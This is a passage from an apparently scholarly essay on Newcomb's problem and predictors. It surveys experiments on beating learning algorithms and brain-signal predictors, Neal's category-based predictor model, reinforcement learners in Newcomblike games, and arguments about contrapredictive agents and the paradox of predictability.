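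Even when people can learn a rule, they may take a long time to do so. A viewer of a talk by Brockbank and Vul (2020), *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, commented that the learning curves stayed flat for about 200 rounds before people began to learn the moderately complex rules. The comment is weak evidence, but 200 rounds is five times as many as the newcomer has seen.

### Steering an opponent that learns

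A player may be able to profit against a learning algorithm without predicting a complicated sequence. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2005) had people play against computers that followed one of five learning rules, without telling them which. The game was a Cournot duopoly, as in Schipper's example, in which two firms choose their output.

The rules were best response, fictitious play (a best response to the opponent's past frequencies), imitation, reinforcement learning, and trial and error. A fuller account of *Rage Against the Machines* describes a large internet experiment in which players often gave up some profit at first to try to influence the algorithms' later choices. Players could exploit every rule except imitation.

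A simplified market shows how steering works. Suppose the price is $12 minus the total output, but never below zero, and production costs nothing. In equilibrium, the player and the computer each produce 4 units and earn $16 a round. If the computer always makes the best response to the player's last output, the player can produce 6 units every round. The computer then settles on 3, and the player earns $18 a round.

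A player who also foresees how the computer will react can do slightly better with a cycle:

| Player's output | Computer's output | Price | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | $0 | $0 |
| 8 | 0 | $4 | $32 |
| 6 | 2 | $4 | $24 |
| 4 | 3 | $5 | $20 |

The player floods the market once and earns nothing, but the computer produces nothing in the next round. The player averages $19 over the whole cycle. The participant Schipper describes settled into a four-step cycle of this kind.

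An imitating computer copies whichever output earned more in the previous round. If the player and the computer both start at 4 units and the player raises output to 6, the player earns $12 and the computer $8. The computer then raises its output to 6 as well, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. If the player then cuts output to 3, the player earns $9 and the computer earns $18 and stays at 6. Even a player who has learned the rule perfectly cannot make the computer cut its output by threatening to produce more.

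These results are relevant to the step of dealing with an opponent that adapts. The players were not playing a zero-sum game, so their success doesn't contradict the limits on profiting from a no-regret learner in matching pennies.

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi tested whether people do better against a simple learning algorithm than against one that also models them. They assigned each of 76 students to one of two roles in a competitive game with two actions. Both roles would have earned the same amount under equilibrium play. Equilibrium play uses the action with the largest possible payoff two thirds of the time in the easier role, but only a third of the time in the harder role.

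Each student played 100 rounds against each of two computer opponents and knew that the opponent would adapt. One opponent used fictitious play. The other also estimated how its own moves would change what the student did next.

Students in the easier role earned more against fictitious play than against the more sophisticated opponent, while those in the harder role earned about the same against both. Griessinger and colleagues found a similar difference between the roles when computers played each other, so how much players could gain from a weak opponent depended on the game itself as well as their skill.

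The comparison does not show that the students exploited the weaker algorithm, because they could earn more against it than against the stronger one without earning more than they could have guaranteed themselves. Their choices do suggest that many tried to model their opponents. In a related experiment with 64 people playing each other, a model that accounts for a player's influence on their opponent best described most players, but simpler models better described nearly a third of them.

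### A predictor that reads brain signals

Even a player who can learn complex rules has nothing to exploit if the predictor detects the choice itself. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people could win a "duel" against a computer. The computer monitored their brain activity for the readiness potential, a slow electrical signal that begins more than a second before a spontaneous movement.

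Ten people played the game, which Schultze-Kraft (2016) describes in detail in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*. A green light started each trial. The player waited two seconds and could then press a foot button at any time, unless the light turned red. Players' bonuses depended on how many presses they completed without interruption and how long they waited before pressing.

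In the first stage, the light turned red at random times, and the computer used the recordings to learn what each player's brain activity looked like before a movement. In the second stage, the computer checked the latest 1.2 seconds of activity every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red when it predicted a press. Before the third stage, the experimenters told players that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable.

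| Result of the trial | Random red lights | Computer predicting | Players trying to be unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player presses before a red light and wins | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Player presses just after a red light and the computer wins | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Player starts to move after a red light but stops | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Player does not move after a red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

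Trying to be unpredictable made no significant difference to how often players won, and the readiness potential looked the same in all three stages. But in the third stage, players were told that the interruptions depended on their previous actions, when the computer was actually reading their brain signals. Anyone who varied their timing to avoid a pattern was therefore defending against a different kind of predictor.

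In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) had 19 participants make 300 presses, and after each press showed them the size of the readiness potential that had come before it. Participants tried to find a mental strategy that would make this number smaller. The researchers found no evidence that anyone could do this while still moving spontaneously. The rules forbade abnormal movements, so people might still be able to hide the signal by moving in an unusual way.

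Players could sometimes make the duel computer's prediction wrong by cancelling the press it had predicted. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, report that people could cancel a movement if the light turned red at least 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. In some trials without movement, brain activity suggested that the player had been preparing to press and had then changed their mind. Cancelling gained the player nothing, since winning required a press before the red light. Players also knew of the prediction only because the light turned red.

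The later results are less favourable to the computer than an earlier report, *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel* (2014), which says that players consistently lost. In the third stage, players won 30.8% of trials and the computer won 22.8%. If movements that players started and then stopped also count as wins for the computer, its share rises to 39.1%, but its lead over the players could easily be due to chance. In the great majority of trials that the computer won, the red light came on only after the player's leg muscles had become active, so the computer was often detecting a movement that had already begun.

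The duel is relevant to the first step, working out what the player can win. Against this kind of predictor, the player has to know the rule and also control the signal.

### What repeated games leave open about a single choice

Most of the successful players in these experiments learned through repetition. A student who misjudged a rock-paper-scissors program lost one round and could adjust in the next. A player in Newcomb's problem has only other people's results to learn from, and these experiments hardly tested that kind of learning.

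The stakes were also small. In Griessinger and colleagues' experiment between people, 1,000 points were worth €1, so the largest payoff in a round was about ten cents. Brockbank and Vul's students received course credit. A prize of $1,000,000 might make people think harder or behave in ways not found in the predictor's data, and the results don't show which effect would matter more.

The rat experiment and the duel also had different payoffs from Newcomb's problem. In both, the player gained when the computer failed to predict a choice, whereas a one-boxer who learns to be unpredictable could become less likely to get the million. Shafir and Tversky's participants faced payoffs like those in Newcomb's problem, but their predictor did not exist.

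The brain-signal predictor had an easier task than Omega in one respect: it only had to detect a spontaneous movement shortly before it happened, whereas Omega must forecast a deliberate decision before the player has finished thinking about it. Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues cite research in which the readiness potential was almost absent before deliberate choices based on value. A computer that can detect when people are about to press a foot button might therefore have no useful signal when they decide how many boxes to take.

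## Newcomb's problem when you know something of Omega's method

In August 2026, Neal described a predictor that can forecast how many boxes someone will take without using brain signals. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and bases each forecast on how other members of the category choose. Height can be useful even if it doesn't influence anyone's choice, since it may be associated with something that does. Neal wanted to show that Newcomb's problem could occur with present-day technology, but his model also lets us work out what a player gains by learning part of the predictor's method.

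### Sorting people into categories

The model uses three numbers for each category i:

- wᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to the category.
- qᵢ is the share of its members who take one box.
- pᵢ is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member.

The predictor estimates w and q from data and chooses p. Its accuracy on one-boxers, R₁, and on two-boxers, R₂, is then

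R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

where Σ means the sum over all categories. In the first equation, the denominator is the share of the population who take one box. The numerator is the share who take one box and receive a correct forecast. The second equation does the same for two-boxers.

Neal gives an example with two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
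| Share of the population (w) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share of members who take one box (q) | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| One-boxers, as a share of the whole population | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Two-boxers, as a share of the whole population | 0.76 | 0.09 |

The obvious method is to forecast the more common choice in each category. The predictor would then be right about 0.11/0.15 = 73.3% of one-boxers and 0.76/0.85 = 89.4% of two-boxers. To make the two accuracies equal, as Neal requires, the predictor must sometimes forecast one-boxing for randomly chosen members of category 1. With p₁ = 0.139 and p₂ = 1, it is right about 77% of each group, the highest equal accuracy these categories allow.

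As a result, the predictor's overall accuracy falls from 87% to 77%, below the 85% it would score by predicting two-boxing for everyone.

Equal accuracy can require a predictor to forecast one-boxing for people who will probably take both boxes. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% take one box, and everyone outside it takes both. The highest equal accuracy is 94%, and to reach it the predictor must forecast one-boxing for 94% of the category. A two-boxer in this category would therefore find the million 94% of the time.

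More facts allow finer categories, but twenty yes-or-no facts already define more than a million categories, too many to observe one by one. Neal suggests a statistical model that considers the facts only in pairs, which needs 231 estimated numbers instead of about two million. The predictor could then group people into a few bands by their estimated probability of one-boxing.

Estimating q is also difficult because people may not do with real money what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. Neal's predictor therefore has to start by falsely convincing a sample of people that it already has a certain accuracy. It records their choices, then repeats this with other figures until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Neal thinks this would take ample funds and a willingness to deceive people, but no new technology.

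### What a player can infer

If a player knows their category and the probability p that the predictor uses for it, their choice provides no further evidence about whether the opaque box is full. In the 77% example, the box has a 13.9% chance of being full for any member of category 1 and a 100% chance for any member of category 2, however many boxes the player takes. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore both recommend taking both boxes.

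Neal finds an example of this in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), who favour one-boxing. A predictor called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The student, whom the story seems to mock, takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000. Neal points out that she knew nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she could have worked out that the opaque one was empty and that taking it alone would leave her with nothing.

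People usually know their own age and height, but they may not know their brain volume or which variant of a gene they carry. Suppose a player knows all the numbers in the 77% example except which category they belong to. Before choosing, they have a 20% chance of being in category 2. Taking one box raises this to 0.11/0.15 = 73.3%, and taking both lowers it to 0.09/0.85 = 10.6%. The probability that the opaque box is full is therefore

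0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 ≈ 77% for a player who takes one box, and

0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 ≈ 23% for a player who takes both.

The predictor's stated accuracy applies exactly to this player, and would do so even if the player did not know w, q or p, because the result is the same for any values that give that accuracy. The causal calculation instead uses the probability before the choice that the opaque box contains $1,000,000, which is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.139 ≈ 31%, for both options. One-boxing is then worth $311,000 and two-boxing $312,000.

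A player may also know their category but not how its members choose. If they take one box, that is some evidence that others in the category tend to do the same, and therefore that the predictor forecast one-boxing.

Neal calculates the effect for a predictor with 70% accuracy. The player knows the size of each category and starts by treating every value of q as equally likely, then rules out combinations that would make 70% accuracy impossible. With two categories of equal size, the predictor's accuracy for this player is still 70%. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, it is 71.7% for someone in the larger category and 63.1% for someone in the smaller one. With three categories containing 20%, 30% and 50% of people, the figures are 64.4%, 67.7% and 73.6%.

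Prior opinions about the categories can make a larger difference. In one of Neal's examples, a player in the 20% category expects two-boxing to be more common in both categories, especially the other one. To be right about enough one-boxers, the predictor probably has to forecast one-boxing for most of the player's category. The player should therefore expect to find the million 76.9% of the time after taking one box and 71.3% after taking both.

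Players also know things about themselves that the predictor does not, such as whether they got a headache while deliberating. Neal models this with a second set of categories that only the player can see. If one player in five has a certain trait, a 70% predictor might be right 56.2% of the time for players with the trait and 73.5% for those without it. These figures again assume the player has no prior view about how each group chooses. If the player doesn't know whether the trait is common or rare, the accuracy can return to 70%.

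Having studied the predictor's record is probably a rare trait of this kind. But even 56.2% accuracy is well above the 50.05% threshold for one-boxing under evidential decision theory.

The table gives the evidential expected payoffs for these states of knowledge.

| Predictor's accuracy | What the player knows | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | They are in category 1, where p = 0.139 | $139,000 | $140,000 |
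| 77% | They are in category 2, where p = 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 77% | Not which category they are in | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| 70% | Not which category they are in | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 70% | They are in the 80% category, but not how its members choose | $717,000 | $284,000 |
| 70% | They are in the 20% category, but not how its members choose | $631,000 | $370,000 |
| 70% | The same, but they expect two-boxing to be more common, especially in the other category | $769,000 | $714,000 |
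| 70% | They have a trait, shared by one in five, that the predictor cannot see | $562,000 | $439,000 |

Once the boxes are filled, a player who would otherwise take one box gains only $1,000 by learning their category and its p. Learning the method before the examination could be worth far more. If the category depends on something a player can fake, such as an answer in an interview, a category 1 player who passes for category 2 raises the chance of a full box from 13.9% to 100%, which is worth about $861,000 on average.

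### How much more the predictor must know

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, calculates how much more a predictor must know than the player for one-boxing to have the higher evidential payoff. His predictor has all the player's information and some more, uses it to estimate the probability that the player will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability.

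Let c be the player's own estimate of the probability that they will take one box. The player doesn't know the predictor's estimate, but can work out its variance, v, which measures how far it is likely to be from c. With M dollars in a full opaque box and K in the transparent one, one-boxing is at least as good when

v / (c(1 − c)) ≥ K/M.

The left-hand side is the chance that the box is full if the player one-boxes, minus the chance that it is full if the player two-boxes. If the predictor knows nothing that the player doesn't, it makes the same estimate as the player, so v is zero and taking both boxes is better.

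With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, the predictor needs very little extra information. If the player thinks they are equally likely to take one box or both, the predictor's estimate need only differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. A predictor that knew which of Neal's two categories the player was in would estimate either 5% or 55%. The left-hand side would be 0.04/0.1275 ≈ 0.31, about 300 times the required figure.

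Hoang's result assumes that the player and the predictor have the same prior beliefs. He expects the general pattern to hold when each side knows things the other does not, but does not prove it.

### Does the answer under full knowledge settle the matter?

Most philosophers on both sides accept that a player who knows their category and how the predictor treats it should take both boxes. They disagree about whether a player who doesn't know this should also take both.

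The philosopher John Pollock argues that it does in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2010). In a story that Neal recounts, the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one found in people who tend to take one box and the other in those who tend to take both. A player who took a genetic test would then take both boxes, whatever the result. Pollock concludes that an untested player should do the same, and should not pay $500 for the test.

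Neal accepts this reasoning, which relies on the sure-thing principle. If someone would prefer one option to another in every possible state of the world, they should also prefer it when they don't know which state is actual.

Ahmed replied in 2014 that a player's choice is evidence about what is in the box before the test but not after it, so the player faces two different problems and can rationally choose differently in each. He argues that treating this change as irrelevant assumes from the start that evidential decision theory is wrong.

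Causal and evidential theorists can accept the same figures. In the 77% example, two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers within each category. But across the whole population, one-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000, because 73% of one-boxers belong to category 2 and 89% of two-boxers belong to category 1. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A causal theorist compares people within a category because a player cannot change category by choosing differently. An evidential theorist uses the overall averages when the category is unknown, because the choice is evidence of which category the player is in.

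Neal tries to settle the matter with cases where the causal answer seems more obvious. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Ahmed agrees that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. An evidential theorist can explain this by saying that the person already knows they want to smoke, so smoking gives them no new evidence about the lesion.

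In Neal's version, everyone wants to smoke, and the lesion affects which decision rule people use. Deciding to smoke is now bad news, but he still thinks people should do it. Ahmed had already argued that a lesion could not work this way, because it would have to increase smoking even among people who did not know that smoking was a sign of cancer, and their decision rule could not explain that increase. Neal replies that we can easily imagine a world in which everyone knows about the correlation.

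Neal also proposes an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose the population is all adults in Toronto. A player knows that either 80% or 20% of them take one box, but not which. The predictor fills every opaque box if one-boxers are the majority, and otherwise leaves them all empty.

If the player considers the two figures equally likely and sees themselves as typical, taking one box makes it 80% likely that one-boxers are the majority. The evidential expected payoffs are therefore $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. But all the opaque boxes in Toronto have the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. One-boxers often object that two-boxers would be richer if they were so rational, which doesn't apply here because they are.

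An evidential theorist could answer by considering many cities. If 80% of people one-box in half of the cities and 20% do in the other half, one-boxers average $800,000 across all the cities and two-boxers average $201,000. The disagreement is then the same as before, with cities in place of categories.

The two theories also disagree about whether to pay to learn one's category. Neal assumes that the offer is a rare chance that comes after the prediction, so it cannot affect the predictor's data. Causal decision theory recommends against paying, because the player will take both boxes whatever they learn. Neal argues that in the smoking case, evidential decision theory seems to recommend paying to learn whether one has the lesion and then smoking whatever the answer. He considers this clearly irrational.

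Whether evidential decision theory recommends paying $500 in the 77% example depends on whether paying is evidence of the player's category. Causal reasoners have no reason to pay, so paying could be as good a sign of a full box as one-boxing is. The expected payoff would then be $770,000 + $1,000 − $500 = $770,500, which is $500 more than from taking one box without the information. If paying is no evidence of the player's category, the chance of a full box is only 31%, and the expected payoff after paying is about $311,000. Evidential decision theory would then recommend taking one box and refusing the information even if it were free.

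A causal theorist will find either recommendation strange, but Ahmed can answer that the information changes which choice is rational. The argument from full knowledge therefore doesn't refute evidential decision theory, because an evidential theorist can reject the sure-thing principle when the choice is evidence about the state.

Pollock also supports taking both boxes by saying that a rational and informed player will average $501,000 if the two gene variants are equally common. Neal agrees with the advice but objects that players who expected this much from taking both boxes would not be facing Newcomb's problem. In the real problem, two-boxers expect the opaque box to be empty because it usually has been for people who made the same choice.

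Neal suspects that single-gene stories make the causal argument less convincing because they are unrealistic. He instead imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores. A player who doesn't know which of these it uses, or how any of them is connected to the choice, can still see that taking both boxes is better under every explanation. An evidential theorist can reply as before that the choice is evidence about what the box contains until the player learns which explanation is true.

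### What people choose

Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) reports the experiment with the imaginary MIT program, in which 65% of the 40 participants took only the opaque box. The transparent box held 20 points, and the opaque box held either 250 or nothing. The experimenters claimed that the opaque box held the 250 points for 92% of one-boxers and 17% of two-boxers. At those rates, one-boxing would be worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5, so most participants chose as evidential decision theory recommends.

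Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a rule that was right about 70% of the time. It would have supported the same recommendation, with one-boxing worth 175 points on average and two-boxing 92.5. Neal thinks it plausible that the experimenters could have built a real predictor that was well over 50% accurate and stayed accurate after they announced it.

Shafir and Tversky described most participants' reasoning as quasi-magical thinking rather than evidential reasoning. In quasi-magical thinking, people act as if their choice could affect something already settled, without believing that it can. They had seen a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where many people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, as does one-boxing by someone who would take both boxes after learning what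 was in the opaque one.

The choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, since a consistent evidential reasoner would also have taken one box. The conditions differed considerably from those Neal sets for Newcomb's problem. The stakes were about a dollar, and participants probably spent little time on this question, because the session lasted around 40 minutes and included dozens of others.

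*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* compares the result with earlier and later ones. In 1974, 74% of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in said they would take one box, and in a small 1979 experiment 17 of 19 participants did. In the first of the paper's two new studies, most participants took one box. In the second, which did more to rule out the idea that a choice could affect an earlier prediction, most took both.

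The paper suggests that the better this idea is ruled out, the more people take both boxes. If so, some participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment may have taken one box because they thought their choice could influence the program, rather than because they accepted the evidential argument. Under causal decision theory, anyone who believed this should also take one box, so the number of one-boxers does not show how many people reject that theory.

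### Programs that play again and again

A computer program can play a version of Newcomb's problem thousands of times and learn from the results. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study programs that estimate the average reward from each action. Such a program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries the others in case its estimates are wrong.

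The predictor has access to the program's policy (the probability with which it takes each action) but cannot predict which action it will take in a given round. It fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the program's probability of taking only that box. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing pays 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty.

| Program's probability of one-boxing | Average reward from one-boxing | Average reward from two-boxing | Overall average |
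|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to take one box, but under any fixed policy the program earns 5 more in the rounds when it takes both. A program that starts by taking both boxes half the time will therefore take both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and the program's average falls from 7.5 to 5.

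Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, which means that every action it uses is the best available given that the program is following that policy. If the policy included a worse action, the program would eventually estimate that action's value as lower and move away from it. In this game, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. The proof requires the program to keep trying every action. A program that stopped trying two-boxing early on could keep taking one box and earn 10 a round.

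The result would differ if the predictor forecast each action with a fixed accuracy. At 90%, one-boxing would earn 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and two-boxing 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, so the program's estimates would favour one-boxing. As in the button game, the result depends on whether the predictor responds to the player's habits or to the choice itself.

A program can also learn to one-box against the first predictor if it estimates the value of whole policies instead of single actions. For example, it could follow each policy for 100 rounds and compare the totals, which would be 1,000 for always taking one box and 500 for always taking both. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners generally end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected payoff.

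Some programs never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he expects the man to choose. The man gets 10 if he avoids Death and 0 if they meet. As in matching pennies, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which earns an average of 5.

A program that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot learn to do this, because at any time it strongly favours one city. Other programs choose more evenly between actions with similar estimates. In a variant where the best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that these programs reliably learned this policy if they reduced their random exploration slowly enough.

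Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an infra-Bayesian agent, a program that evaluates whole policies. It can consider a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst of them. In this test, the opaque box held $10 or nothing and the transparent box held $1.

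If the agent takes one box with probability x, a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability

x(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor therefore forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with 50% accuracy ignores the policy and guesses at random. Since the agent also receives the extra $1 whenever it takes both boxes, its average payoff is

10 × [x(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − x).

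The average payoff rises with x, the probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls when α is below it. At 55% accuracy, every policy earns $5.50 on average. At 90%, always taking one box averages $9 and always taking both averages $2. When Aryal and colleagues varied the accuracy from 50% to 100%, the agent took both boxes below 55% and one box above it, which matches the formula.

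Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it did not discover this by playing. The test shows that the agent can calculate the best policy against a known predictor, but not that it could infer a predictor's accuracy from its record.

Aryal and colleagues contrast their agent with a causal decision theorist, who they say would take both boxes. However, the predictor in this test reads the agent's policy before forecasting, so the choice of policy affects what goes into the opaque box. A causal decision theorist who could choose a policy before the predictor read it would also take only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%.

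## Simulation, randomising and the agent that can compute the prediction

A player who knows part of Omega's method can estimate what is in the opaque box. If the player could carry out the whole method, they would know Omega's forecast exactly and could choose the other option. In matching pennies, doing this would win every round.

### Working out the forecast and doing the opposite

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that nobody could predict a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any other difference between their options. He called such people contrapredictive. His argument started with self-defeating predictions. For example, if an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a bad record, the driver may take more care and prove the agent wrong.

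If a contrapredictive person chose at random among n options, the predictor would be right once in n tries on average. Working out the prediction and avoiding it would be better, since that succeeds every time. If surprising the predictor is worth u, the improvement over randomising is u/n on average. A player who earned $1 for each surprise and nothing otherwise would gain an average of 50 cents a round over randomising with two buttons, but only one cent with a hundred.

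Scriven's proof makes three assumptions about the person who chooses:

- They choose rationally and could physically take any of the options.
- They are contrapredictive towards this predictor.
- They know all the information that the predictor uses, and can work out what it implies before they have to choose.

If the information implied that the person would press heads, the person would work this out and press tails, making the prediction false. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. The predictor might still guess correctly, but it could not be confident in the guess.

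Scriven accepts that a predictor can succeed if the person is mistaken about what information it has. The newcomer might copy the button program's rule without realising that the program also has a record of how she uses the copy. The program could then predict her press.

The predictor cannot solve this by working out its prediction and then reversing it. Lewis and Richardson explain in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that however often the predictor reverses itself, it must settle on a final prediction, and the person will work out that prediction too and do the opposite. They reject Scriven's argument, but for a different reason.

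### Who can finish the calculation

If a predictor fails because it ran out of time, that shows only that this predictor was too slow. To show that a choice is unpredictable in principle, Scriven needs a predictor that can do all the calculation it requires and a person who can do enough calculation to copy it. Lewis and Richardson use the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that both can finish. They see no reason to accept it, because the amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does.

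Suppose the button program can simulate the newcomer for up to 1 million steps, and names tails if the simulation has not finished by then. She can run the program for up to 10 million steps before she presses a button. The program's simulation of her includes her own run of the program, so it does not finish in time and the program names tails. Her run of the program finishes within her 10 million steps, so she sees that it names tails and presses heads.

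With the limits swapped, she can run the program for only 1 million steps, and she presses heads if it has not finished. The program can simulate her for 10 million steps, which is enough to show her running out of time and pressing heads, so it names heads and wins.

Any given player could face a predictor with enough computing power to foresee their choice, and any given predictor could face a player with enough to avoid its prediction. Lewis and Richardson warn that people easily slip from these two true statements to the false one that both sides could finish their calculations when playing each other.

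They also consider a player who can postpone the choice for as long as the calculation takes. If a player could do this, a predictor could too. If the two met, neither would stop before finishing, so both would calculate for ever. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

In a game where one side wants to match and the other wants to differ, the side that can finish running the other's rule in time to act therefore wins. For the predictor, acting means committing to a forecast before the player moves. The "evil twin" in Nachbar's theorem has the same advantage, because it is designed around the strategy it has to beat.

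### The paradox of predictability

Later writers removed the race to finish by having the predictor reveal its forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that flashes red if someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, and green if they enter the prediction that it will flash red. Such a device would be easy to build even in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Yet a predictor that knew those laws and that state should be able to foresee which light would flash. This conflict is known as the paradox of predictability.

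Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce it to two conditions. Let P be the revealed prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. The predictor is right if P = A. The device ensures that A = not-P. Together these require

P = not-P,

which has no solution. More knowledge or faster calculation cannot change this. If the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no solution, it may know perfectly well that the device will then choose 1. But if it printed 1 instead, the device would choose 0.

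An observer outside the world would not have this problem, because the device could not respond to their prediction. The problem also disappears if the device always does what is predicted, since any prediction would then come true.

Rummens and Cuypers think that Lewis and Richardson were wrong to focus on the speed of calculation. If the predictor must deliver its forecast at a fixed time before the action, the device has time to respond to it, however fast the predictor is. A predictor could avoid this by waiting until the device no longer had time to react, but that would hardly count as prediction.

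Omega also has to meet a deadline, but it keeps its forecast hidden in the opaque box. Rummens (2022) observes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor can hold a correct prediction in its memory as long as it does not reveal it. A player who wants to defeat Omega must therefore compute the forecast, which is again subject to the limits on calculation. Omega is assumed to be far more powerful than a human player, so it is likely to be the one that finishes its calculation.

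Making both boxes transparent would reveal the forecast. Neal points out that Omega could not be right about a player who takes both boxes when the second is full and only the second box when it is empty. The player would leave with $1,001,000 if Omega had forecast one-boxing and with nothing if it had forecast two-boxing. Omega would be right about a player with the opposite plan, whichever forecast it made.

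Philosophers disagree about what the paradox shows. Ismael argues that no predictor inside the world can know enough to be certain of the future. However many facts it collects, it must also know that nothing else could affect the result. In relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so there are always events that the predictor cannot yet know about but that could affect the result.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst compares the paradox with Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing showed that anyone with such a program could build another that did the opposite of whatever the first predicted. Computer scientists did not ask for a further explanation, and perhaps the paradox needs none either, but Dorst would prefer one. On the view he favours, laws of nature summarise the whole history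 of the world, including what the device will do, so a predictor cannot know all the laws before the device acts.

*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. In any case, these arguments concern perfect prediction, and none of them rules out a predictor that is right 90% of the time about people who cannot see its forecasts.

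### When computing the forecast makes a player poorer

In Newcomb's problem, a player who computes Omega's prediction and finds that it is two-boxing can prove Omega wrong only by giving up the $1,000 in the transparent box. A player who cares only about money will not do this, which leads to a problem called "agent simulates predictor".

Suppose the player is a program with much more computing power than Omega, and each side has the other's code. The player reasons as follows:

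1. It runs Omega's calculation to the end and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast is now a known fact, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one.
3. The player therefore takes both boxes, whatever the forecast turns out to be.

Omega cannot repeat the player's long calculation, but it can see from the code that the player will take both boxes whatever the forecast, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The player correctly computes that the box is empty, takes both and gets $1,000. A weaker program that could not compute the forecast might have taken one box and received the million.

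The player can finish running Omega's rule before it acts. Knowing the forecast never changes what it does, though, because its best reply to either forecast is the same, unlike in matching pennies.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by the forum user orthonormal, gives two exact versions of the problem in which each side searches for proofs about the other. One side uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms that can prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true.

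The player looks for a proof that one of its options leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, then to $1,000, then to $0. It takes the option named in the first proof it finds, or both boxes if it finds none. Omega looks for a proof of what the player will do, and leaves the box empty if it finds none.

| | Player searches | Omega searches | Player takes | Player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player simulates Omega | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a set length | Both boxes | $1,000 |
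| Player trusts Omega | ZFC proofs up to a set length | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | One box | $1,000,000 |

In the first version, Omega's search is finite, so the player can prove its result by following it step by step. If the forecast is one-boxing, the player finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the forecast is two-boxing, the highest payoff it can prove is $1,000, from taking both. Omega has a short proof that the player will take both boxes whatever the forecast.

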